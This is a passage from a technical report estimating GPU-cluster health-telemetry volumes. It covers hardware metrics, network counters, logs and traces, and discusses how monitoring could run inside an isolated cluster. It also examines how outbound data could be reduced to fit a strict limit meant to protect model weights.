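These add up to about 3.9 TB, somewhat less than the stated total. The storage system accounts for 85% of it, and most of that has little to do with failing disks. In Adamson and colleagues' figures, the largest stream by far records individual requests to Frontier's file system, at 111,000 messages and 45 MB per second. Engineers don't need this stream to find broken GPUs, but they might need it to find the kind of storage problem that held up Lablup's 60-node job, so it makes sense to keep it where someone on site can search it.

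The 537 GB of power and temperature data is about 23 times Summit's daily average in 2020. Much of the difference is probably due to format, since Summit's figure is for compressed files and the 537 GB almost exactly matches Frontier's 540 GB a day of 105-byte messages. Anyone comparing clusters by terabytes per day has to check whether each figure is for messages or compressed files.

The volume of system logs is harder to estimate. Shin, Osborne and colleagues put it at 8.6 GB a day, but Adamson and colleagues measured 84 GB a day from Summit's system logs alone in May 2023, and over 300 GB a day from a log stream on Frontier. The two accounts may have counted different logs or filtered them differently. Either way, an operator can't calculate log volume from the size of the machine.

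Log volume also varies much more than hardware telemetry. Frontier's hardware telemetry peaked at just over 1% above its average rate, while Summit's system logs peaked at more than three times their average. Adamson and colleagues mention system failures as a cause of short bursts, so log volume can jump when engineers most need to read the logs.

### Counters on the network

The GPU metrics don't cover the network that connects the nodes, which has thousands of its own ports and cables. Many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a fast type of network, and manage it with NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM). By default, UFM collects two sets of counters from each port, according to NVIDIA's *Telemetry*, part of the UFM manual. It collects about 30 counters of bandwidth, congestion and errors every 30 seconds for live charts and alarms, and a longer set of about 120 every five minutes for detailed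 diagnosis.

On each port, the 30 frequently sampled counters together produce one reading per second, and the 120 sampled less often produce only 0.4. A lower sampling rate therefore lets an operator keep four times as many counters for less than half the data volume.

NVIDIA found that the history of the frequent counters took up 100 MB of disk space an hour on a network of 1,000 nodes with eight ports each, when UFM saved the counters every 30 seconds. If UFM stores all 30 counters, that is about 3.5 bytes per reading, so UFM compresses the data less than Prometheus does. By default, UFM saves the counters only every five minutes, which would cut the total to about 10 MB an hour.

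With eight ports per node, the example cluster would produce 1.25 GB of telemetry an hour at the 30-second rate, which is 347 kB per second or 30 GB a day. At the default rate, it would produce about 3 GB a day.

### What AI clusters have reported

Published figures from AI clusters are harder to compare, because each one counts something different. The figures from Lablup's 504-GPU cluster are the closest to ordinary health monitoring. Four programs on each node collected data every 30 seconds, covering the GPUs, the operating system, the chassis and the scheduler. They produced 751 metrics and 126 GB of uncompressed data in 55 days, an average of 26.5 kB per second. The formula gives 25.2 kB per second for 63 nodes with 751 readings each, every 30 seconds at 16 bytes per reading. The match is partly luck, since some metrics have a separate value for each GPU, but it suggests that the formula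 works for AI clusters as well as supercomputers.

Lablup used only about 305 of the 751 metrics to study failures. Many of the others were statistics about the internal workings of software, such as a file system. The programs that collect metrics export whatever they can read by default, so a cluster's raw telemetry volume is a poor measure of how much its engineers use.

In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) sampled 756 GPUs every second on an academic cluster. In 31 days they collected 162 GB of data, including power, clock speeds, activity, network traffic and details of each job. That is about 80 bytes per GPU per second, or around four bytes for each of roughly 20 fields. Some fields are text, which takes more space than numbers, and they kept only the seconds in which a GPU was assigned to a job. Each server wrote between 20 and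 100 MB of compressed logs a day. The collection program used less than 0.05% of the processor's time, so sampling every second puts little load on the nodes.

*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a fine-grained monitoring study of a GPU cluster, sampled 10 times per second, the fastest rate DCGM offers. Even that is too slow to show individual GPU programs, called kernels, which often finish in microseconds or a few milliseconds. Tools that can record each kernel slow the job down too much to use across a whole cluster.

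Tracing a job, which means recording the individual operations inside it and when they happen, produces far more data than sampling the GPUs' condition. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteDance's system for finding the GPU responsible for a stalled or slow job. During a group communication, the system records how much data each GPU has sent about every 100 milliseconds until the operation finishes. A 10,000-GPU job generates about 3 TB of these traces a day, or 35 MB per second, and ByteDance deletes them after one day.

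Very little of that data needs continuous monitoring. A stall on one GPU can spread through the whole job within a few hundred milliseconds, so Mycroft continuously monitors no more than ten GPUs. It fetches records from the others only after something looks wrong, and just for the short period around the problem. The 3 TB has to be available nearby for these fetches, but Mycroft doesn't read most of it. At ByteDance, it detected anomalies within 15 seconds in 90% of cases.

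Other companies also treat traces separately. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a diagnosis system for clusters of over 10,000 GPUs that sends data out of each machine by two paths. Small measurements, such as the time taken by each training step, go straight to a metrics database for dashboards and alerts. Raw traces go to a separate program, which saves them in full and condenses the kernel records into short statistics for the metrics database. Engineers can compare these statistics across GPUs as the job runs, and the dashboards never have to handle the full traces.

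Metrics about the model can also be a heavy load. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a job on 4,096 GPUs that produced nearly 6 million metric messages per training step, or almost 1,500 per GPU. They covered things such as the size of the model's updates. Combining the messages during the training step would have added several seconds and roughly doubled its length, so StepFun sent them to a separate server, which cut the delay to about 100 milliseconds. These messages describe the model and its training, not the health of the hardware, but a monitoring system that gathers everything in one place will hold both kinds of data.

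### The illustrative cluster

The GPU metrics for the illustrative cluster can start from the 54 fields per minute that Falcon, ByteDance's fault prediction system, reads from each GPU. At two bytes per reading:

100,000 GPUs × 54 fields × 1/60 samples per second × 2 bytes = 180,000 bytes per second

That is 180 kB per second, or 15.6 GB a day. Reading the same fields every second would produce 60 times as much, 10.8 MB per second or 933 GB a day. The higher figure is less certain because frequent readings should compress to less than two bytes each, but Lei and colleagues' data took around four bytes.

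Scaling up the published measurements gives a range for the other kinds of data. The Lablup row assumes that its 126 GB, stored at 16 bytes per reading, would shrink to two bytes per reading.

| Data from 100,000 GPUs | Average rate | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| XID errors, at Summit's rate per GPU | 6 bytes/s | 0.5 MB |
| 54 GPU fields every minute | 180 kB/s | 15.6 GB |
| Frequent UFM network counters, saved every 30 seconds | 347 kB/s | 30 GB |
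| All of Lablup's metrics, every 30 seconds | 657 kB/s | 57 GB |
| 54 GPU fields every second | 10.8 MB/s | 933 GB |
| 54 GPU fields ten times a second | 108 MB/s | 9.3 TB |
| Communication traces, at Mycroft's rate per GPU | 347 MB/s | 30 TB |

The GPU fields and network counters together come to 527 kB per second, close to the 657 kB per second from Lablup's broader set of metrics. A reasonable estimate for routine health monitoring on a cluster of this size is therefore 0.5 to 0.7 MB per second, excluding logs and traces. The format matters almost as much as the sampling rate. Sending the 54 fields every minute as 105-byte messages like Frontier's would take 9.5 MB per second, nearly as much as sending compressed readings taken every second.

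An ordinary network could easily carry any of the metric streams. The GPU fields take 180 kB per second, or about 1.4 megabits per second, which is less than a high-definition video stream. But that is enough capacity to move the model's effective 100 GB in under a week, and more than 1,100 times the 159 bytes per second that RAND's SL4 limit allows after its safety margin. At 159 bytes per second, one minute of the GPU fields (10.8 MB) would take 19 hours to send, and a single two-byte temperature reading from every GPU would take 21 minutes.

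## Who outside receives the data, and could their work be done inside?

A limit of 159 bytes per second leaves no room to send everyone a copy of the readings, so an operator has to ask what each outside recipient does with them. Five groups usually receive health data:

| Recipient | What it does with the data | What the operator loses without it | Can the work move inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Diagnoses GPU faults, suggests repairs, studies failures across many sites | Expert diagnosis, early warning of faults seen elsewhere | Most of it, apart from learning from other sites |
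| Server and network vendors | Replace parts, trace firmware and cabling faults | Spare parts, help with unfamiliar faults | The analysis can, but the supply of parts can't |
| Cloud provider or landlord | Repairs rented machines, plans power and cooling | Timely repairs and maintenance notices | Yes, with staff on site |
| Remote on-call staff | Respond to alerts | Cover at nights and weekends | Yes, with more staff |
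| Cooling software | Adjusts the coolant as the load changes | Some energy and possibly some speed | Yes, and it works better there |

### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA receives data from GPU clusters mainly through Fleet Intelligence, which it made generally available in 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU node. The agent gathers readings from DCGM and other sources and streams them to NVIDIA's cloud, where the operator can see every GPU on one dashboard. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so customers can check what it sends.

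NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists 45 kinds of machine details, which the agent collects once, then again when they change. They include the node's hostname, its private and public IP addresses, the hardware address of each network interface, the serial numbers of the GPUs and disks, and the versions of the operating system, driver and GPU firmware. NVIDIA gives a reason for collecting each. For example, it uses GPU serial numbers for warranty claims and returns, and public IP addresses for tracing and auditing outside access.

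The agent also collects more than 50 recurring metrics. Most are health signals, such as temperatures, clock speeds, power draw, memory errors, remapped rows and NVLink errors. Others describe the GPU's workload, such as memory use, NVLink traffic, and the time the arithmetic units spend on each number format. Some free text also leaves the cluster. According to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, the service analyses XID errors using the raw kernel message.

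The agent exports data once a minute by default. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration*, an operator can choose any interval from one second to 24 hours. Four switches, all on by default, control whether the exports include metrics, events, machine information and health check results. An operator can also turn off parts of the agent by name, and NVIDIA's example removes the profiling metrics that show how each GPU spends its time. Separate routines, each with its own switch, run an hourly inventory and a daily attestation, a cryptographic check that the GPU is genuine. An operator who wants to withhold serial numbers should therefore probably turn off the inventory as well as the machine information, and then inspect the outgoing data.

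Exporting less often is not enough to fit a tight limit. There are about as many recurring metrics as Falcon's 54 fields, so the illustrative cluster would send at least 180 kB per second at the default setting. At the slowest setting, one snapshot of 55 metrics a day would average 127 bytes per second at two bytes per reading. That is four fifths of the limit of 159 bytes per second, for data too old to catch most faults. Readings taken a day apart would also compress less well, to more than two bytes each.

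The agent needs a two-way connection too, so it couldn't send data straight through a one-way gateway. NVIDIA's *Usage* describes how the agent enrols by exchanging credentials with NVIDIA's server. The agent also retries failed exports, which it can detect only from the server's reply.

The agent has an offline mode for sites without a network connection. The operator chooses a folder, a file format (CSV or JSON) and a duration, such as five minutes, and the agent writes its readings there. Because every run has a fixed length, this mode suits a one-off check or a sample for a support engineer better than continuous monitoring.

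An operator who wants continuous monitoring can run the ordinary agent without enrolling it. The agent then sends nothing to NVIDIA but still stores 24 hours of readings on the node. If the operator opens a network port, their own Prometheus database can also collect the readings. NVIDIA expects the agent to use under 500 MB of memory and under 1% of the processor's time.

Collecting the data inside is therefore easy, but the operator loses the analysis done in NVIDIA's cloud. That analysis groups related XID errors into a single burst, identifies the likely fault, assesses whether it disrupted a job and recommends a repair. The service also checks each node against NVIDIA's database of known security flaws and keeps a year of history by default. An operator could keep the history locally and bring in copies of the flaw database and NVIDIA's published repair advice, but expert judgement about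 unusual faults is harder to import.

### What data from other sites is worth

The best argument for sending data to NVIDIA is that it can use failures at one site to learn about failures at others. NVIDIA plans to continuously collect anonymous fault data from all its customers, and expects this to improve the failure prediction models in future releases. The service did not include those models when it became generally available, so their benefit is still unproven.

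The argument is plausible because serious faults are rare, so more GPUs would supply more examples to learn from. However, Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service covers a little over 100,000 GPUs, about the size of the illustrative cluster. An operator that large could learn from roughly as many GPUs as the whole service covers. ByteDance trained Falcon on data from its own machines.

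Data from other sites would be useful more for its variety than its volume. Those sites run different firmware, cooling and workloads, and one of them might encounter a new fault months before the lab does. Delta's A100s and H100s failed in such different ways that an operator's experience with one generation of GPU may not help much with the next.

An operator can benefit from this learning without sending out any data, because the results arrive as software. NVIDIA also runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud, and it turns what it learns there into new health checks in DCGM and GPUd, another open-source monitoring program that the agent uses. One lab would lose little by withholding its data, but if every lab with a very large training cluster did the same, NVIDIA would know less about how its chips fail under the heaviest use, and the checks would get worse for everyone.

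NVIDIA first described the service as optional software that customers install themselves. Martin reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it, to help prevent smuggling. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system judges a chip's location partly from communications latency, the time messages take to travel. Measuring that delay requires a live connection, so operators could not send saved files instead. As announced, the requirement would be hard to reconcile with an air-gapped cluster at one of these providers, though it does not cover a lab that owns its machines.

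NVIDIA has also tried to reassure customers who worry about outside control, saying that the software can only read data, not change a GPU's settings, and that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors. A lab protecting model weights worries instead about data leaving the cluster, and read-only software can still send data out.

### Server and network vendors

Much of the analysis that network vendors offer already runs on site, as UFM does. NVIDIA's *NMX Telemetry (NMX-T) Documentation* describes a newer system that collects telemetry from devices across the data centre, uses machine-learning models to find patterns and predict faults, and can reconfigure the network. An operator who runs this software on site loses little by not sending counters to the vendor.

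Vendors are harder to replace when hardware breaks. The vendor needs to know the part, its serial number and the fault code. At IBM's highest failure rate, the illustrative cluster would send 625 requests a month, or about 62 kB at 100 bytes each, well within any of RAND's limits. An operator can make these requests less urgent by keeping spare parts on site and training its own technicians to fit them. The requests would then only replenish the stock.

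Faults that nobody on site recognises are harder to handle. A vendor's engineers ask for detailed logs, which cannot be reduced to 100 bytes, and a warranty claim may also need evidence.

### Cloud providers and landlords

When a lab rents its cluster from a cloud provider, the provider has to keep the machines working. It uses health data to find failing nodes, replace them and schedule maintenance. Since version 1.3, Fleet Intelligence has let cloud providers create their own alert rules for machines that their tenants use, and each party sees only its own rules.

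Health data can also flow from the provider to the customer. Data Center Frontier's *AI at Scale* describes how the cloud provider CoreWeave sends hardware events to its customers' training monitors, so that an engineer can match a drop in training speed to a physical fault. A one-way gateway into the lab could carry these events and the provider's maintenance notices.

The provider's management software would be difficult to move inside. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Details Rack Scale Engineering for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists separate CoreWeave tools for managing racks, liquid cooling and the life cycle of each node. A provider normally manages many sites with the same tools, and controlling nodes remotely takes a two-way connection. To keep that connection inside the boundary, the provider would have to install a separate copy of its tools on site and station staff there to run it.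 The lab would then pay for a small, dedicated cloud and lose some of the economy of scale that makes renting attractive.

A landlord who supplies only space, power and cooling needs much less data. They have to know how much electricity and coolant each room uses, and can meter both where they enter the room, without any data from the servers. Even Summit's complete cooling and power plant records averaged 8 bytes per second.

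Landlords want this information live. Uptime Institute's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026), an analysis by a data-centre research organisation, describes a global colocation company (one that rents out space in shared data centres) that is exploring one-way gateways to get it. The company wants to see the spare power and cooling at all its sites and then move GPU work to wherever there is room. A one-way gateway can send out the power and cooling data, but moving the work requires commands to travel the other way. The model weights would also have to move with the work, so a lab under a strict limit on outbound data could share its power and cooling data but could not let its work be moved.

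### Remote on-call staff

Engineers at home receive alerts, look at dashboards and log in to fix problems. NVIDIA's *Settings* offers alerts by email, Slack message and automatic calls to other software, and a useful alert could be as short as a node number and a fault code. Dashboards and logins need more bandwidth, and a login also gives an intruder with a stolen password a way in.

Moving this work inside requires separating the alert from the repair. Software on site can handle the first minutes of a fault, and staff there can handle what it can't. An engineer at home could still receive a short alert and drive in, which would be quick enough for a predicted failure or a lost network adapter, but not for a hung job.

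Round-the-clock cover is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so filling one position takes more than four full-time people, even before allowing for holidays and illness. A lab that wanted separate specialists in GPUs, networks, storage and cooling on every shift would need at least 17 people.

### Software that controls cooling

Cooling software differs from the other recipients because it continually sends commands back. In a liquid-cooled data centre, an ordinary controller adjusts the coolant distribution units, which supply the racks, after sensors detect a temperature change. Coolant warms slowly, so this correction comes three to five minutes late, according to Phaidra (2026), a company that makes control software for data centres. Thousands of GPUs can go from idle to full power within seconds, so operators avoid overheating by keeping the coolant colder than necessary, which wastes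 energy.

In March 2026, Phaidra announced the results of a pilot with CoreWeave, NVIDIA and the data-centre operator Applied Digital. Its software tracks each rack's power draw, which rises before the coolant warms, and changes the coolant unit's settings in advance. This cut the response time to under 10 seconds. In tests on production clusters, including one training language models, temperatures overshot their target by 75–80% less than under a well-tuned ordinary controller. Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* reports that spikes fell from 5–6 °C to about 1 °C.

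The figures come from the company that sells the software, and they measure temperature, not training speed. Amazon's GPUs ran as fast at 60 °C as at 50 °C, so a cluster with ample spare cooling might gain mainly by running warmer coolant to save energy. Phaidra has since described using the method beyond the pilot, across a 100 MW GPU cluster.

Uptime Institute judges that such a fast response probably requires a continuous two-way link between the power equipment on the racks and the controllers of the coolant units. If the control software ran in an outside cloud, power readings would have to leave the site and commands return within seconds. A one-way gateway would block the commands, and a two-way link would let anyone who took over the cloud software change the whole cluster's cooling, so the control software belongs on site.

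The cooling controller can run on the building's own control network, outside the enclave that holds the model weights. It can get its readings from a meter on each rack's power supply, and it sends commands to the coolant units instead of the servers, so no data crosses into or out of the enclave.

Moving the controller on site has few drawbacks. Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) describes training the software on a detailed simulation of an NVIDIA cluster, then letting it learn for several hours on the real one. Phaidra could do the simulation training at its own offices and deliver the result as an update, and the later learning already happens on site. Phaidra would lose data for improving later versions. If the software fails, the coolant units return to their ordinary control, so the operator loses efficiency but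 keeps its cooling.

### A monitoring system that runs entirely inside

The main parts of an on-site monitoring system already exist. The collectors, queue and Prometheus database from NVIDIA's monitoring guide can all run on site, and so can the unenrolled Fleet Intelligence agent. These parts detect faults, and NVIDIA's open-source NVSentinel acts on them in clusters that run Kubernetes, widely used software for assigning programs to machines.

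NVIDIA's *NVSentinel Overview* and NVIDIA's *NVSentinel Data Flow Documentation* describe the process:

1. Monitors watch DCGM for overheating, memory errors and XID errors, and search the system logs for driver crashes and NVLink errors.
2. A monitor that finds a fault creates a short record with the node, the affected GPU, the error code, whether the fault is fatal, and a recommended action.
3. NVSentinel saves the record in a database, which runs by default inside the cluster it monitors, as NVIDIA's *External Datastore Support for NVSentinel* explains.
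4. One module cordons the node, which stops Kubernetes from starting new work there. Another drains it by removing the programs already running.
5. A further module requests a GPU reset, a reboot or a repair, and NVSentinel can carry out the reset or reboot itself. Resetting one GPU takes seconds, while rebooting the node takes minutes.

NVSentinel responds to faults according to rules that the operator can edit. In the examples in NVIDIA's *Automate Kubernetes AI Cluster Health with NVSentinel*, a single corrected memory error is only logged, repeated uncorrectable errors lead to quarantine, and a driver crash leads to a drain. None of this needs a person or an outside connection. One monitor does need an outside connection to check cloud providers' maintenance schedules, but operators can choose which parts to install. When a fault needs new hardware, NVIDIA's *Fault Remediation* describes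 how the system sends a request to the operator's repair process, which could be a team on site.

NVSentinel is fast enough for most faults that stop a job. *GPU Fault Detection with NVSentinel on Azure AKS*, an account of a hands-on test, reports about 20 seconds between injecting a fault and cordoning the node. NVIDIA uses the system on more than 40,000 GPUs, but the largest of those clusters has about 1,100 nodes, and nobody has publicly shown that it works on 12,500, the size of the illustrative cluster.

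When NVSentinel drains a node, a conventional training job on it still has to restart, so NVSentinel saves only the time spent finding the fault. The operator can set NVSentinel to let programs finish first, but a training run that lasts for months would then keep the bad node for months. Acting automatically on false alarms could be worse than doing nothing, and NVIDIA enables only the monitoring by default. Once the operator turns on quarantine, a circuit breaker stops NVSentinel from removing many nodes at once during a cluster-wide problem.

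The rules work best on faults that have a known code, and about half of Lablup's failures had no such code. An inside system therefore also needs tools that compare nodes with one another, as Amazon's Guard does, and tools that combine different kinds of records, as Lablup's engineers did by hand.

NVIDIA is trying to automate that second task. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets*, describes a platform that links data from GPUs, networks, storage, schedulers and jobs in one map of the cluster, so that operators can trace a slow job to the component responsible. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Adds Workload Monitoring to Its Minerva AI Factory Platform* (2026) notes that the October release was a limited-access beta. A lab with a strict limit on outbound data could run such a tool only on site, because the tool uses nearly all the data the cluster produces.

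NVSentinel can also send event records outside, but they are too large for the tightest limits. NVIDIA's *Event Exporter* gives a sample record of about 650 bytes for a single XID error, and NVIDIA's deployments handle tens of millions of events a month. Even 10 million a month on 40,000 GPUs would scale to 25 million on the illustrative cluster. Sending those records would take about 6 kB per second, nearly 40 times the limit of 159 bytes per second. Software inside would have to merge and shorten the records first.

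### The costs of moving inside

An inside team sees only its own cluster, so it will take longer to resolve some faults that are new to it but that NVIDIA's engineers have already diagnosed elsewhere. The lab could hire former vendor engineers or pay the vendor to station staff on site. It could also use the agent's offline mode to collect a small sample of readings about one fault, and have a person review the sample before it is sent out.

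Improvements arrive more slowly too. A lab that follows the SL5 draft has to approve every update to the software in its enclaves, and monitoring tools change often. NVSentinel had 13 releases between its launch and March 2026. Some updates fix serious errors, such as an early Fleet Intelligence update that corrected a bug that had shown GPUs as working after uncorrectable memory errors. If a lab had taken a month to approve that update, its dashboards would have kept showing faulty GPUs as healthy during that month.

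Faster approval is risky because an attacker could use any update to bring in malicious code. NVIDIA reduces this risk for NVSentinel by publishing a verifiable record of how it built each package, which a cluster can check before running it. The check shows where the package came from, but not that the code is safe. Updates that contain only rules, such as a list of error codes and responses, would be easier to review than new programs, and NVSentinel's rules are short enough for a person to read.

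Uptime Institute argues that most data-centre operators will find it increasingly hard to justify keeping their building systems and computers on separate networks, because live data helps them run more computing with the same power and cooling. It also says that physical air gaps are rare outside military and similar settings, and that staff often move data across supposed gaps with USB drives or remote-access software. A monitoring system that makes daily work too slow would encourage the same habits, so a system inside the restricted network has to be good enough that engineers have no reason to work around it.

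Security clearance adds to the cost of each extra employee, and a larger on-site team also creates a risk that someone will carry a disk out of the building, which a remote engineer reading a dashboard cannot do. A lab can limit this risk by putting monitoring staff on the wider isolated network, where they can see health data without access to the weights, and letting only a few technicians, working in pairs, touch the machines in the enclave.

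## How small can the outbound summary be?

Routine monitoring of the illustrative cluster produces 0.5 to 0.7 MB per second, more than 3,000 times the 159 bytes per second that RAND's SL4 limit allows after its safety margin. Software inside the boundary therefore has to condense the readings into a small summary. Every method discards some information, so the choice of method determines which faults an engineer outside can still see.

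A single signal makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose each of the 64 GPUs in a rack measures its temperature every second, and each value takes one byte. One minute of outbound data would then take up:

| Outbound data | Bytes per minute |
|---|---|
| Every reading from every GPU | 3,840 |
| Four statistics for each GPU | 256 |
| One reading from each GPU | 64 |
| Four statistics for each node | 32 |
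| Four statistics for the whole rack | 4 |
| An alert when a GPU crosses a threshold | Usually 0 |

### Longer intervals

The simplest way to shrink the summary is to take readings less often, but this misses anything that starts and ends between two readings. On Summit, GPUs went from nearly idle to full load in under half a minute, and their temperatures followed within seconds. The largest swings in a job's power draw most often repeated about every 200 seconds. Readings every minute would show that cycle, but readings every ten minutes would fall at arbitrary points in it and make it look random.

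Longer intervals also delay alarms, because most detectors wait for several abnormal readings in a row. Kadel, Li and Chen (2026), in *INSIGHT-HPC*, describe a fault detector that takes one reading per minute. Most of its physical checks, such as whether the fans speed up when the incoming air gets warmer, must fail for three to five consecutive minutes before they count. At one reading every ten minutes, the same rule would take 30 to 50 minutes. Bidollahkhani and colleagues, who had to work with ten-minute readings, set their dropout threshold at 3,000 seconds, or five missed readings.

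Faster sampling uses more processor time. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (2025) describes a system that takes 100 samples a second to diagnose sudden delays on GPUs. It detects a problem in about 5.1 seconds and uses 1.21% of the processor's time. Removing its probe for incoming network traffic made it about 7 percentage points less accurate at diagnosing network problems. These tests used disturbances such as bursts of traffic, so they give only indirect evidence about failing hardware.

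An operator can keep the outbound stream small without slowing the sampling. Only the summary counts against the limit, so nodes can take a reading every second while software inside the cluster sends out one summary a minute.

### Minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation

For Oak Ridge's study of Summit's power use, Shin, Oles and colleagues divided each node's one-second readings into ten-second windows and kept the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) for each metric. This replaced ten numbers with four, a 60% reduction. One-minute windows would give a 93% reduction.

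The mean temperature alone would not be enough. A GPU that spends 50 seconds at 60 °C and 10 seconds at 77 °C averages 62.8 °C, which looks harmless, but it would probably have throttled at 77 °C. The maximum records the spike, and the standard deviation of 6.3 °C shows that the temperature was unsteady.

These statistics are also easy to combine. Each node can pass on its lowest and highest readings along with three running totals: the number of readings (n), their sum (S) and the sum of their squares (Q). A program for the whole rack adds up the totals from its eight nodes and computes:

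mean = S / n

standard deviation = √(Q / n − (S / n)²)

The result is the same as if the program had read every value. Medians don't combine this way, because a rack's median can't be calculated from its nodes' medians.

The four statistics lose the order of events within the window, which affected a finding from Summit. Several kinds of GPU error seemed to occur more often on GPUs that were cooler than the others in the same job. Shin, Oles and colleagues suggest that averaging may explain this. If a GPU fails and goes idle while the rest keep working, it cools down, which lowers its average for those ten seconds. The statistics can't show whether the GPU was cool before it failed or only afterwards. Oak Ridge had kept the one-second readings, so it could still check.

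### One summary for each rack

Grouping by rack reduces outbound data far more, but it hides which GPU has a problem and can hide the problem entirely. If one of 64 GPUs runs 20 °C hotter than the rest, the rack's mean temperature rises by only 0.3 °C. The maximum rises by much more, but it doesn't identify the GPU.

Even the maximum temperature can be hard to interpret. Shin, Oles and colleagues studied a job that ran on nearly all of Summit. At one moment, almost all the GPUs drew within 62 W of one another, but GPU temperatures still varied by 15.8 °C, probably because of differences in manufacturing and in how well the cooling reached each GPU. A high maximum may reflect a GPU that always runs warm, so comparing a rack's maximum with its past values is more useful than comparing it with a fixed limit.

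A similar problem occurs when a detector combines many metrics into one score. Kadel and colleagues measured how much each node's overall profile differed from those of other nodes on the same job, but a fault that affected only one metric could go unnoticed in the total. They added a separate check for nodes that drew much more or less power than their peers.

Missing data needs its own value at every level. During the Summit job, telemetry was missing from 24 nodes, including all 18 in one cabinet. Shin, Oles and colleagues gave that cabinet a separate colour on their temperature map. A summary that used zero or the last known temperature instead would have made the cabinet look cold or healthy.

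### Sending only changes or alarms

A node can also send a reading only when the value changes. Summit's BMCs did this, but the monitoring system still received almost as many readings as if they had sent every one, probably because power readings taken every second rarely repeat exactly.

Sending only changes would save much more on values that seldom change, such as whether a node is healthy. Fourteen bits can identify one of 12,500 nodes, and two more can give its new state, so each change takes two bytes. A thousand changes a day would take only 2 kB. But if a message gets lost, the receiver has the wrong state for that node until the state changes again, and a receiver behind a one-way gateway can't ask for another copy. The receiver also can't tell whether silence means that nothing has changed or that the sender has stopped working. Sending the state of every node at regular intervals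 solves both problems.

An alarm is more selective because it reports only changes that matter, but someone has to define what counts as abnormal. *Seeing is believing* (2025), a paper on detecting inefficient hardware, notes that many on-machine detectors need a record of healthy behaviour for comparison. That record takes a lot of resources to create and maintain, and it may not exist in clouds with many kinds of hardware. The boundary between healthy and abnormal is also unclear, so these detectors are prone to false alarms.

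Normal behaviour also changes over time. Kadel and colleagues found that the usual temperature of the air entering one node shifted noticeably after maintenance, so they calculate each node's statistics separately for the periods before and after such events. Comparing nodes running the same job, as Amazon's Guard does, avoids much of the problem.

Kadel and colleagues' system condenses readings into alerts. It flags statistically unusual readings, compares each node with others doing similar work, and checks whether the node's power and temperature make physical sense. It merges the flagged minutes into episodes, so that a two-hour fault produces one alert, and a trained classifier scores each episode. In one example, a GPU node's power jumped from 690 W to about 915 W. The statistical check flagged the jump, but the system raised no alert because a job had just started and the other checks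 found nothing wrong.

Operators can choose among three alert tiers:

| Tier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0.979 | 0.525 |
| Confirmed | 0.913 | 0.817 |
| Candidate | 0.813 | 0.899 |

An operator who sent out only critical alerts would have very few false alarms but would miss nearly half the faults. Real faults may be harder to detect than these results suggest, because Kadel and colleagues injected 140 of the 169 test events themselves. Only eight of the cluster's 118 compute nodes had GPUs. The classifier also scored each episode after it ended, so the test doesn't show how well the system would work during a fault.

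The processing takes little computing power. Kadel and colleagues measured a processing time of 0.13 milliseconds per node for each minute of telemetry, using one GPU and 20 processor cores. If that rate held on the illustrative cluster, the same hardware would process each minute of data in under two seconds.

### Replacing a log with a fault label

Logs are the hardest data to shrink with statistics, since text has no mean or maximum. Software can instead read the log locally and send out only the type of fault. Agarwal and Ekbal (2026) describe GPUAlert, a program that launches a training job, saves everything the job prints, and emails the job's owner when it ends. If the job failed, GPUAlert compares the saved text with 15 patterns, starting with the most specific, and uses the first match. The order matters because one crash can print several messages. A missing file, for example, produces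 a generic error report along with its own message, and the generic report is less useful for finding the cause.

Agarwal and Ekbal tested GPUAlert on 474 logs. Its macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over all fault types so that rare types count as much as common ones, was 0.998. A search that used the same patterns in no particular order scored 0.830. A method that used only the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops, scored 0.133 because most kinds of failure return the same number.

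Agarwal and Ekbal reproduced 12 of the 15 fault types on a real GPU, and GPUAlert scored 0.997 on those. They used recorded examples for the other three, which they couldn't reproduce on their machine. Most of the 12 were software errors, such as a missing file or a division by zero, so the result is not evidence that GPUAlert can diagnose broken hardware. For many hardware faults, the XID code already works as a label. GPUAlert also correctly classified 23 of 24 logs from public issue trackers, but that is a small sample.

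All the reproduced logs came from one V100, an older GPU model, and the evidence is strongest for single-GPU jobs. Agarwal and Ekbal warn that when a job across many nodes hangs, the process that GPUAlert watches may print nothing. On the illustrative cluster, one dead GPU could also cause thousands of healthy nodes to log communication errors. Software inside the cluster would have to compare the errors' labels and times to find the original fault, or these secondary errors would fill the outbound stream.

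A label that distinguishes 15 fault types and "no fault" takes four bits. GPUAlert's emails also suggest a remedy, but the suggestion is fixed for each type, so an engineer outside could look it up. The label omits details such as the name of the missing file or the line of code that failed. An error that no specific pattern covers falls into a general category or matches nothing.

When a file is too large to attach, GPUAlert lists its name and size in the email. Similarly, an outbound summary without room for every alert should include the number left out.

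### Oak Ridge's refinement stages

Oak Ridge combines several of these methods in a series of stages called Bronze, Silver and Gold. Shin, Osborne and colleagues describe Bronze data as a long table in which each row is one reading from one sensor. For Silver, software groups the readings into fixed intervals, such as 15 seconds, so that sensors with different sampling rates line up. It then puts all the readings for a node in one row, and may add the job running there. For Gold, the software selects and groups the data for a particular use, such as a chart or training a prediction model.

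Their diagram of the system gives four rates:

| Stage | Volume per day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data or Bronze | About 1 TB | 11.6 MB/s |
| Bronze or an intermediate stage | About 10 GB | 116 kB/s |
| Silver | About 1 GB | 11.6 kB/s |
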